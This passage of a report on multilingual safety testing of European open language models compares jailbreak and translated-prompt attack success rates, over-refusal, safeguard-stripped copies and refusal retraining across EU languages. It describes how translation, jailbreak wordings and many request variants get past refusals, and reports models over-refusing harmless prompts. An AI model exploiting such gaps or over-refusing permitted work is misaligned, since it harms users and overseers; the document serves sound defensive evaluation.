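The comparison between languages is doubtful because of the judge, Llama Guard 3. Meta did not train it on Catalan, and Salamandra's developers found that it labelled some harmful Catalan prompts as safe. It made the same mistake in Spanish, though less often. If it also missed harmful answers, the true rates in both languages are higher than measured, and Salamandra's apparent advantage in Spanish may not be real. The developers lacked the time and budget for human labels. They also did not test the 2B and 40B models, or any model in Basque or Galician.

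The developers also tested for social stereotypes, using questions whose correct answer is "unknown" because the text does not give enough information. The instruction-tuned 7B model chose "unknown" only 4% of the time in English and 7% in a Spanish version adapted to Spain. Its answers matched a stereotype more often than they contradicted one, by 15 percentage points in English and 22 in Spanish.

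### EuroLLM-22B, Teuken-7B and the EU Institutional LLM

*EuroLLM-22B* describes no benchmark that tests refusal, even in English. MSafeTemp's evaluation track has prompts in all 35 of the model's languages, so an outside laboratory could test refusal in each of them without translating anything. A full run takes about 213,000 answers per model.

The Salamandra team compared its models with Teuken-7B on tasks such as reading comprehension, mathematics and translation, but did not run its attacks on Teuken. MSafeTemp's results do not cover Teuken either.

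DG Translation's EU Institutional LLM outscored the original Mixtral in every language of a benchmark based on EU institutional texts, according to Slator. Neither that benchmark nor EU MMLU measures refusal, although DG Translation may have run safety tests that the press coverage does not mention. The Commission's document summariser probably receives few harmful requests, but the licence lets EU companies build chatbots on the same model, and they would need to know how it handles them in each language.

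### Apertus beside five other open models

Neuwinger and colleagues tested three versions of Apertus and five other open models on MSafeTemp's prompts. They used gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, an OpenAI model for classifying content, to judge the answers. Their two English baselines are the original prompts, as published in HarmBench or WildGuardMix, and English versions that went through the same rewriting as the prompts in other languages, but without translation.

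The table gives the results, as percentages, for the WildGuardMix prompts, which are nearly all jailbreaks. The last column is the share of answers that were usable. Some were not, because the model repeated itself endlessly or returned nothing.

| Model | Original English | Rewritten English | Translated (43 languages) | Over-refusal | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 17.0 | 95.4 |
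| gpt-oss-20b | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 45.1 | 91.1 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 29.6 | 94.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.7 | 11.9 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 96.0 |
| Apertus-8B | 4.3 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 | 85.7 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 2.8 | 4.1 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 99.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 3.2 | 4.3 | 14.2 | 7.5 | 85.3 |

The HarmBench prompts are plain requests in 60 languages:

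| Model | Original English | Rewritten English | Translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

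On WildGuardMix, the prompts' success rate against Apertus-70B rose from 3.2% in the original English to 14.2% in translation, a 4.4-fold increase. But rewriting the English prompts without translating them raised the rate to 4.3%, so the translated prompts succeeded 3.3 times as often as the rewritten English ones. Using rewritten English as the baseline also lowers the ratio from 2.4 to 1.7 for Apertus-8B and from 4 to 1.4 for Apertus-v1.5-8B.

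One possible reason is that some of these models' developers trained on the original English prompts, which are in WildGuardMix, a public training collection. That would make the English baseline look too good.

The unusable answers affect the results less. Counting them all as harmless would lower Apertus-70B's rate of harmful answers in translation on WildGuardMix from 14.2% to about 12%. On HarmBench, where the researchers also scored unusable answers, the model's rate still rose from 5.3% in rewritten English to 13.0% in translation.

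### Do safeguards weaken outside English?

Half of the models, Olmo and all three versions of Apertus, gave harmful answers more often on the translated prompts than on either English baseline, in both WildGuardMix and HarmBench. Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss averaged 0.5% or less everywhere. Gemma gave harmful answers more often outside English on WildGuardMix but less often on HarmBench, and Llama gave them most often in English on both.

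Olmo and Apertus are also the only models of the eight whose developers published the training data and code along with the weights. A plausible cause of their weakness is that universities and non-profit institutes spend less on multilingual safety training than Google, Alibaba or OpenAI, but the experiment did not test this. Openness is an unlikely cause. If lower spending is the cause, other public European models probably have the same weakness.

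The results also show that testing only in English can be misleading. Olmo refused or safely answered all 200 of the original English HarmBench requests, but it had the highest rate of unsafe answers to the translated requests among the eight models.

Some of the difference between languages seems to come from how readily a model refuses any prompt, including harmless ones. Llama refused 0.7% of the harmless HarmBench prompts in English but 27.8% in Dutch and 15.8% in Swedish, so its lower attack success rates in those languages partly reflect general caution. Apertus-70B refused more of the harmless prompts in English (15.2%) than in Hungarian (2.2%), where its attack success rate was 24.0%.

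### Apertus in the official and regional languages

The next table gives the three Apertus models' results, in percent, on the HarmBench prompts. English is the rewritten version, and Portuguese is Brazilian.

| Language | Attack success, 8B | Attack success, 70B | Attack success, v1.5 8B | Over-refusal, 8B | Over-refusal, 70B | Over-refusal, v1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.8 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 20.9 | 15.2 | 33.0 |
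| Bulgarian | 10.1 | 19.9 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 26.0 |
| Croatian | 11.2 | 21.5 | 2.3 | 10.5 | 2.1 | 22.3 |
| Czech | 7.8 | 12.4 | 0.5 | 18.0 | 5.9 | 35.7 |
| Danish | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.6 | 15.7 | 8.9 | 28.5 |
| Dutch | 7.5 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 14.4 | 6.4 | 25.2 |
| Estonian | 8.5 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 3.1 | 22.2 |
| Finnish | 14.4 | 16.9 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 26.9 |
| French | 4.9 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 11.8 | 27.8 |
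| German | 7.7 | 8.8 | 0.1 | 13.3 | 7.8 | 36.0 |
| Greek | 9.3 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 21.7 |
| Hungarian | 10.4 | 24.0 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 20.5 |
| Irish | 10.8 | 13.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 13.1 |
| Italian | 9.0 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 | 30.3 |
| Latvian | 9.9 | 11.5 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 23.7 |
| Lithuanian | 9.8 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Maltese | 10.3 | 14.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
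| Polish | 11.3 | 19.5 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 3.5 | 25.9 |
| Portuguese | 10.8 | 13.4 | 1.2 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 25.3 |
| Romanian | 10.6 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 11.8 | 4.6 | 23.6 |
| Slovak | 8.7 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 | 33.5 |
| Slovenian | 11.9 | 17.1 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 26.5 |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 14.0 | 8.8 | 32.3 |
| Swedish | 7.2 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 29.4 |
| *Regional* | | | | | | |
| Basque | 14.9 | 14.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
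| Catalan | 17.0 | 18.9 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 22.2 |
| Galician | 12.2 | 10.4 | 1.4 | 10.9 | 6.5 | 25.0 |

The larger Apertus model does worse on safety than the smaller one in 20 of the 23 official EU languages other than English. But in RefusEU, the 70B Llama did much better than the 8B version in central and eastern European languages. A larger model therefore does not necessarily give safer answers in Croatian or Hungarian.

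Among the official languages, Apertus-70B has the highest failure rates in Hungarian, Croatian, Bulgarian and Polish. Resource level does not explain this, since Polish is a high-resource language and the low-resource languages Irish and Maltese are close to the average of about 13%. The pattern is probably not specific to these prompts, because the model was also weak in Bulgarian (20.6%), Hungarian (18.7%) and Croatian (18.3%) on WildGuardMix, which starts from different requests.

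Apertus-v1.5-8B behaves more as early research on GPT-4 would suggest. Its highest failure rates in the table are in Irish, Basque and Maltese, and it also refuses the fewest harmless prompts in these three languages. gpt-oss-20b rarely fails, but it fails most often in the same languages, with rates of 2.4% in Basque, 1.7% in Irish and 1.1% in Maltese, compared with 0.6% or less in the other official languages and in Catalan and Galician. Thorough safety training may remove most failures in the larger languages first, leaving a few in the languages where a model has seen the least text.

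Smaller differences in the table mean little. If MSafeTemp's many versions of the same 200 requests give about as much information as 375 independent prompts, as guessed earlier, a measured rate of 10% has a confidence interval of roughly 7% to 13%. The gap between English and Latvian for Apertus-8B (6.8% against 9.9%) could be due to chance, but the gap between English and Hungarian for Apertus-70B could not.

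Among the regional languages, Apertus-8B had its highest rate in Catalan, at 17.0%, more than twice its Spanish rate of 7.8%. Being closely related to a widely spoken language evidently does not guarantee protection. Results were better in Galician than in Catalan, but the 8B model was still less safe in Galician than in Spanish or Portuguese.

### Jailbreaks, repeated attempts and kinds of harm

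Apertus-v1.5-8B looks much safer than its predecessor on plain requests, but only slightly safer against jailbreaks. The researchers put localised HarmBench requests into ten jailbreak wordings, with 300 prompts per language. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, with and without the jailbreak wordings.

| Model | Localised request | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 12.2 | 31.8 |
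| Apertus-70B | 6.0 | 30.9 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.8 | 24.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 11.9 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.1 | below 0.1 |

The newer Apertus did resist the WildGuardMix jailbreaks, which succeeded 2.8% of the time. Its safety training may have covered that style of prompt but not the ten new wordings. A model's score on one set of jailbreaks is a poor guide to its score on another.

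An attacker can also try many versions of one request. Each HarmBench request has about 870 versions across the languages, wordings and fillings. For every request that Apertus-70B had refused in the original English, at least one version drew a harmful answer. The same happened with 42% of the requests that Qwen3.5 had refused, even though its average rate of harmful answers was only 0.4%.

The two older Apertus models also fail on different kinds of harm. Apertus-8B gave harmful answers to 25.1% of the translated HarmBench prompts about misinformation, compared with 11.6% for the 70B. The larger model did worse on cybercrime, at 24.9% against 8.8%, and on chemical and biological topics, at 18.2% against 7.3%. These failures are more worrying in a larger model because it is likely to know more about both subjects. The judge only decided whether an answer was harmful, so the rates do not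 show whether the technical content was correct or useful. The chemical and biological results are also based on only 28 requests.

### How far to trust these scores

Neuwinger and colleagues work at ETH Zurich, which helped build Apertus, and the Swiss AI Initiative supported their work with computing time. The older Apertus models do badly in their test, so there is little sign that the researchers favoured them. An incentive to find a large gap between languages is easier to imagine, because the paper presents the dataset MSafeTemp as a way to improve multilingual safety, and a large gap makes such a dataset look more valuable.

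The bigger weakness is the judge, because nobody has published a comparison of its labels for these answers with those of native speakers. The researchers relabeled 5,000 answers with two judges from another model family, and the direction of the main results stayed the same. This supports the trends but gives little evidence about exact rates.

The judge flagged only 0.4% of Qwen3.5's translated answers, and its rates for Irish (0.2%) and Maltese (0.3%) were also low, so it does not automatically flag text in small languages. But most of Qwen's answers are presumably clear refusals, which are easy to label. Apertus probably gives more answers that combine a warning with partial help, and those caused the most trouble for the judge in the governments' joint exercise.

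The over-refusal scores need the same caution, because the human raters disputed some of MSafeTemp's "harmless" labels. But doubtful labels alone do not explain the difference, since Gemma refused only 7.5% of the harmless WildGuardMix prompts, while Apertus-v1.5-8B refused 29.6%.

### Prelude and what a test of a base model can mean

Prelude 9B has no refusal behaviour, according to OpenEuroLLM, so an attack success rate for it would be hard to interpret. The results for the base version of Apertus-8B show why. The table gives results from MSafeTemp's training experiments as percentages, and lower is better. The averages for the instruction-tuned model differ slightly from those above.

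| Test | Apertus-8B, base | Apertus-8B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, AyaRT (attack prompts) | 12.2 | 0.7 |
| Toxic text, PolyTox (multilingual) | 45.9 | 4.7 |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench prompts | 14.2 | 10.3 |
| Harmful answers, WildGuardMix prompts | 3.1 | 10.5 |
| Over-refusal, HarmBench prompts | 1.6 | 10.3 |
| Over-refusal, WildGuardMix prompts | 44.3 | 12.5 |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench | 2.1 | 82.6 |

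On the WildGuardMix prompts, the base model appears to be three times as safe as the instruction-tuned one and to refuse 44.3% of harmless requests, although nobody had trained it to refuse. This is most likely because it often continued a long prompt instead of answering it, and the judge had to fit the resulting text into categories meant for a chatbot. The paper marks the base model's HarmBench and WildGuardMix figures with a dagger to set them apart.

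Over-refusal scores depend heavily on the prompts, as the OR-Bench row shows. The instruction-tuned Apertus-8B refused eight times as many of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless prompts as of MSafeTemp's harmless HarmBench prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate, using their judge, that about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts are actually harmful, so even a perfect model would refuse some.

Toxicity tests such as PolyTox suit base models because they measure what kind of text a model tends to write, which does not depend on refusals. Salamandra's developers ran a related test in English, Spanish and Catalan to see whether their 2B and 7B base models wrote more negatively about minorities than about majorities. Only the 2B model in English showed a significant difference.

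Testing Prelude for toxicity in each of its languages would help teams that want to build on it, because further training in English may not stop it from producing toxic text in Estonian. The results would also give OpenEuroLLM a baseline for the instruction-tuned version. Refusal tests can wait for that version.

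## Repairing a weak language and testing again

If a model refuses harmful requests in English but answers them in Slovenian, its developer can train it further on refusals. English examples are the cheapest to obtain, so the cost of the repair depends on how far refusals learned in English carry over to other languages.

### Why English refusals carry over only in part

Before a language model writes an answer, it turns the prompt into lists of numbers called activations. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations for harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages, seven of them official in the EU. The activations for the two kinds of prompt differ consistently, and this difference works as an internal signal for refusal. The signal is nearly the same across languages, so training that strengthens refusals in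 English should also affect Dutch or Polish.

However, a prompt has to trigger the signal first. Wang and colleagues found that models often separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, so a harmful request may produce only a weak signal. Ifebi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in three small models. The models usually detected the harm in a request, but too weakly to refuse, and they barely detected it in the languages with the least text.

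Only one of the 14 languages, Yoruba, clearly has few resources. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These figures include muddled answers; in Belarusian, about 16% of the answers were harmful. A score for how distinctly the model separated harmful from harmless prompts (maximum 1) was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.07 in Bashkir and Tajik.

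Ivanova then strengthened the English signal inside the model. The share of harmful prompts the model failed to refuse dropped to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. English safety training probably helps most in languages that already trigger the signal at least some of the time. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, similarly reports that safety training mainly helps in languages that are well represented in pre-training.

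None of Ivanova's three added languages is official in the EU. Latvian and Slovenian probably behave more like Belarusian than like Bashkir, because the same Qwen model gave harmful answers to only about 5% of RefusEU's prompts in each language. There is no comparable evidence for Irish and Maltese.

### Retraining on RefusEU

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested how well refusals carry over by retraining two sizes of Llama 3.1. They started from public copies whose safeguards other people had removed, so that any refusals would come from the new training. On RefusEU's test prompts, these copies had an average attack success rate of 59% for the 8B model and 68% for the 70B.

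The training data consisted of preference pairs. Each pair has a harmful prompt, a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to reduce this quantity for each pair:

loss = −ln σ(β × (Δ refusal − Δ harmful reply))

Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter β, set to 0.1 here, limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable relative to the harmful reply.

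The researchers trained each model on four sets of pairs. The table gives average attack success rates in percent. The six large languages are English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and the six smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training set | Pairs | 8B, large languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, large languages | 70B, smaller languages |
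|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (safeguards removed) | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six large languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All but English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12, balanced | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| *Meta's original, for comparison* | | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough to make a model safe in other languages. The 70B results support this conclusion. English-only training removed most of the harmful answers in the smaller languages, but the harmful answer rate was still 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. With balanced training, the rates were 1.5% and 0.7%.

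However, some of the improvement may come from more training rather than from more languages. The balanced set has 12 times as many pairs as the English one, and the 70B model's rate in the smaller languages falls steadily as the number of pairs grows. A fairer test would compare 34,668 English pairs with 34,668 pairs spread across 12 languages.

For the 8B model, the order is reversed. Its average attack success rate over all 12 languages was 3.5% after balanced training, the worst of the four results, and 2.5% after English-only training. These figures come from a table by Krasnodębska and colleagues, although their text says that balanced training gave the lowest rates for both model sizes. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic text, balanced training also did worst for the 8B model and English-only training did best.

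The stronger argument against English-only training of the 8B model is that the model often stopped answering in the user's language. After this training, only 23% of its answers to Slovak prompts were in Slovak, and the average for the six smaller languages was about 49%. With balanced training the average was 70%, still well below the 84% of the copy without safeguards. The 70B model almost always answered in the right language, whichever set it was trained on.

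A refusal in English still protects a Slovak user from a harmful answer, but the change seems to have affected ordinary requests too. The automatic judge that rated fluency on everyday prompts also rated correctness. In the smaller languages, the 8B model's average correctness score fell from 2.1 out of 5 before training to 1.1 after English-only training and 1.7 after balanced training. These scores are only rough support, because some columns in the paper's fluency and correctness tables repeat the same values, which suggests copying errors.

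The paper's conclusion therefore holds for the 70B model, with some doubt about the amount of data. For the 8B model, English examples were enough to produce refusals but not to keep the model usable in Slovak or Czech. Both models had learned to refuse before someone removed their safeguards. Retraining may have revived some of that behaviour, so a base model such as Prelude, which never had it, might need more examples.

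The experiments do not measure over-refusal, which matters because every preferred answer in RefusEU is a refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues later tested a public version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on RefusEU with MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. The model's attack success rate outside English averaged 0.0%, compared with 3.3% for Meta's original. MultiJail has no harmless prompts, so this test does not measure over-refusal either.

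### Do related languages help each other?

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. The table shows attack success rates in percent for seven of the 12 training languages. The last column averages the rates over the 11 languages not used in training, including those not shown.

| Trained on | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Lithuanian | Latvian | Other 11 languages |
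|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 8.9 |
| Portuguese | 5.3 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 20.9 | 26.1 | 12.1 |
| Polish | 12.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 14.7 | 19.6 | 8.6 |
| Czech | 10.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 16.1 | 18.8 | 8.9 |
| Lithuanian | 26.6 | 18.6 | 14.9 | 20.3 | 15.1 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
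| Latvian | 35.0 | 26.1 | 22.1 | 33.0 | 23.9 | 18.0 | 8.1 | 22.0 |

Training in Spanish or Portuguese helped the other more than it helped any other language. The researchers' other example, Polish and Czech, is less convincing. Czech training worked better for Polish than for any other language not used in the training, but Polish training worked slightly better for Spanish and Portuguese than for Czech. Belonging to the same language family seems to help, but the choice of training language matters more, since English training worked better than Spanish training even on Portuguese prompts.

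Training on Latvian or Lithuanian carried over worst to the other languages. A more likely explanation than poor training data is that the 8B model handles Latvian too poorly for the training to reach the shared signal. Ivanova's results fit this, since the signal she measured with Bashkir or Tajik prompts had little reliable effect on refusals in any language. The Latvian data did contain many false alarms, but the German and French data were no better, and training on them carried over far better, with averages of 6.2% and 3.7% in the other languages.

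A developer whose model scores poorly in Latvian should therefore add Latvian examples to a multilingual or English training set. Training on Latvian alone made the model safer in Latvian, but English training did slightly better even in Latvian (6.2% against 8.1%).

### Retraining Apertus on MSafeTemp

Neuwinger and colleagues repaired the released Apertus-8B in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples. By weight, the mix was 73.5% general instruction data, about 10.5% refusals of harmful prompts, and 16% helpful answers to harmless prompts.

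The second stage was DPO on 58,272 pairs, in which the fine-tuned model generated the rejected answers. In about 91% of the pairs, the preferred answer was a helpful reply to a harmless prompt and the rejected one was a refusal, whereas RefusEU's pairs always have a refusal as the preferred answer. The table shows the results in percent, together with those for the newer Apertus-v1.5-8B, which went through the same two stages.

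| Measure | Apertus-8B, released | After fine-tuning | After both stages | Apertus-v1.5-8B, released | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attack success rate* | | | | | |
| HarmBench prompts | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| WildGuardMix prompts | 10.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Ten jailbreak wordings | 31.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 24.6 | 0.3 |
| *Over-refusal* | | | | | |
| HarmBench prompts | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 | 23.2 | 6.0 |
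| WildGuardMix prompts | 12.5 | 14.2 | 8.0 | 29.6 | 6.0 |
| Ten jailbreak wordings | 5.3 | 20.5 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| *General ability (higher is better)* | | | | | |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 61.6 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 70.2 | 64.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 80.2 | 72.4 |

On plain requests, both rates ended lower than they started, so Apertus-8B did not become safer simply by refusing more. Fine-tuning alone raised over-refusal, and the DPO stage then lowered it. The same recipe worked less well on Olmo-3-7B, whose over-refusal on HarmBench's harmless prompts rose from 2.7% to 19.8%.

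The jailbreak result is the most striking but needs the most caution, because the fine-tuning data included 56,258 harmful prompts in jailbreak wordings and the model may have learned to recognise that style of prompt. EuroLLM-22B was also run on this jailbreak test, so it has a multilingual safety score alongside Salamandra and Apertus. It gave harmful answers 22.1% of the time and refused 11.6% of the harmless prompts, which makes it another candidate for repair.

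The main side effect was worse performance in mathematics. Apertus-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell by 12 points to 51.4%. The base model had scored 49.9%, so the repair removed nearly all of the improvement from the original instruction tuning. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of their general instruction data and the aggressiveness of the fine-tuning caused the drop. A developer could probably avoid some of the loss by mixing the safety examples into its own instruction data from the start.

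Other researchers are trying to change less of the model. The method in *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) uses matched prompts in other languages to update only the neurons that support refusal in English. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), which targets shared safety pathways, reports no excessive refusals after the repair. There are no published results for either method on a public European model.

The Apertus improvement also depends on automatic judges. One OpenAI model labelled the answers used to build the DPO pairs, and a closely related one scored the final test, so the repair may have partly trained Apertus to give answers that this kind of judge scores well. The two judges from another model family also found an improvement on HarmBench, with drops of 6.5 and 13.1 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the main judge. No native speaker has checked the repaired model's answers.

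### Testing the repaired model

Once a developer has used a failed prompt to write new training examples, a better score on that prompt is weak evidence that the model has become safer. MSafeTemp's held-out requests avoid this problem, as do the HarmBench prompts, which come from a separate source. But the same pipeline wrote MSafeTemp's training and test prompts, so they may share a style. Unpublished prompts written by native speakers are a better check.

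The test doesn't need to be large if the repair works well. With the formula used earlier, about 110 independent prompts per language are enough to detect a fall in attack success rate from 10% to 1.4%. Detecting a rise in over-refusal from 3.5% to 12%, as happened in Irish, takes about 150 harmless prompts.

Neuwinger and colleagues left 16 languages out of the training data. Before the repair, Apertus-8B's attack success rate averaged 11.0% in these languages and 10.2% in the 43 non-English languages that were included. After it, the averages were 2.3% and 1.1%. The table shows HarmBench results, in percent, for three languages in the training data and five left out.

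| Language | In the training data | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | Yes | 8.9 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Latvian | Yes | 9.5 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Slovenian | Yes | 11.9 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| Basque | No | 13.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 12.3 |
| Catalan | No | 16.6 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Galician | No | 11.7 | 0.8 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
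| Irish | No | 10.6 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
| Maltese | No | 10.1 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Safety improved in Catalan, Galician and Maltese without any training examples in those languages. Over-refusal more than tripled in Irish and Basque, so part of the drop in attack success rate there probably reflects general caution. Little carried over to some languages, despite the good average. In Zulu, the attack success rate only fell from 12.4% to 9.7%. Developers therefore need to test the model in each language, even if they may be able to leave some out of the training data.

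The literature review on low-resource languages cites evidence that introducing new languages in fine-tuning can disrupt existing safety behaviour. After a repair aimed at Slovenian, the tester should therefore retest the model in English, German and the other languages, using the same prompts as before so that a paired test can detect small changes.

One set of harmless prompts isn't enough to measure over-refusal. The repaired Apertus-8B refused 6.3% of HarmBench's harmless prompts but 34.6% of OR-Bench's, down from 82.6% before the repair. Knowledge tests can also miss damage. In the RefusEU experiments, the retrained 8B model's average on a multilingual version of MMLU stayed within about half a point of its starting score, even as its everyday answers in the smaller languages got worse. The repeat test should therefore include mathematics, everyday writing tasks and language consistency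 on harmless prompts, and a native speaker should read some of the answers.

### What repair cannot secure

Developers of public European models release the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and change them. In RefusEU's experiments, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B had an average attack success rate of 3.0% across the 12 languages, while a public copy with its safeguards removed had a rate of 67.9%. The copy had lost almost no general ability, scoring 73.0% on multilingual knowledge questions compared with 73.4% for the original.

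A good repair in Latvian protects people who use the released model, or a product built on it, without changing its safeguards. It offers little protection against someone who wants harmful answers and is willing to alter the model or download an altered copy, even if the licence forbids it.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. A company that trains Apertus further on its own Estonian customer messages may lose some of the refusals the developer added. The score on the model's release page then no longer applies to the company's chatbot, so the company needs to repeat the test on its own version, including in languages other than Estonian.

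For the most serious harms, the developer should ask what the model could help someone do if it never refused. This matters most for EUROPA because of its size. Its developers need to find out before they release the weights, because they cannot recall downloaded copies.

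## Who in Europe can run these tests

Testing a model in all 24 official EU languages requires prompts, access to the model, computing time, an automatic judge and native speakers who check the judge's labels. All of these except the native speakers cost a university group very little. The EU has started to pay for AI evaluation, but most of that money goes to other kinds of tests.

### Prompts, models and computing

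Testers no longer need to write a basic set of prompts from scratch. MSafeTemp's public set covers every official language. The 699 prompts from the governments' joint exercise are also public, in languages including English and French. Vij and colleagues published them with Moonshot, the open-source toolkit Singapore's institute used to run the exercise.

Anyone can download most public European models. The main exception is the EU Institutional LLM. The ETH Zurich researchers who tested Apertus would need an EU partner to get access to it. The AI Office's legal power to evaluate a model matters more for closed commercial models, because their developers otherwise decide what outsiders can see.

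Computing is cheap as well. Kanepajs and colleagues spent $134.54 on running their models, or a little over half a cent per answer. At that price, one model's answers to the joint exercise's 699 prompts in 24 languages would cost about $94. The smaller Apertus fits on a single graphics card, so a laboratory that owns such a card would pay for little more than electricity.

EUROPA will be harder to run. Its 400 billion parameters take up about 800 GB of memory at the usual two bytes each, which requires ten or more large graphics cards. Few university groups have that many to spare, but EuroHPC's supercomputers do.

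Automatic judges such as PolyGuard are free to download. A small team can therefore run a very broad test, as the three MSafeTemp researchers did, as long as it accepts the judge's labels.

### The cost of reading the answers

Government testers have already used the joint exercise's prompt set, so it is a convenient basis for an estimate. In 24 languages, its 699 prompts give 16,776 answers per model. If two native speakers each spend two minutes on every answer, which is a guess, the reading takes about 1,120 hours. At the €50 an hour assumed earlier for prompt writers, that costs about €56,000, several hundred times as much as generating the answers.

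| Who reads the answers | Hours for 24 languages | Cost at €50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two speakers read all 699 answers in each language | 1,118 | €56,000 |
| One speaker reads all 699 | 559 | €28,000 |
| One speaker reads a sample of 300 and a second rereads 50 of them | 280 | €14,000 |

Someone would also have to translate the prompts into the 22 official languages that the exercise did not cover. If correcting a machine translation takes three minutes, which is another guess, correcting all 15,378 would take about 770 hours and cost €38,000. Testers could then reuse the translations for every later model.

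None of these sums is large for a public programme. Five builders have released instruction-tuned public models (Teuken, Salamandra, Apertus, EuroLLM and the EU Institutional LLM). Testing one model from each would cost about €70,000 with the sampling design, or €280,000 if two people read every answer.

Recruitment is a bigger problem. Two readers in each of 24 languages means 48 people, each working about 23 hours, or three working days, per model. Few people will train for a job that lasts three days. The readers also have to agree on what counts as harmful, which the four Korean reviewers in the joint exercise often failed to do, so preparing them could take longer than the reading. The work is also unpleasant, since the answers deal with violence, abuse and hatred.

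Volunteers are no easier to find, and MSafeTemp got few forms back. Paying people would probably attract more of them, but Maltese speakers who also know content moderation would still be hard to find.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to provide documents and other information. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model under Article 92. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability.

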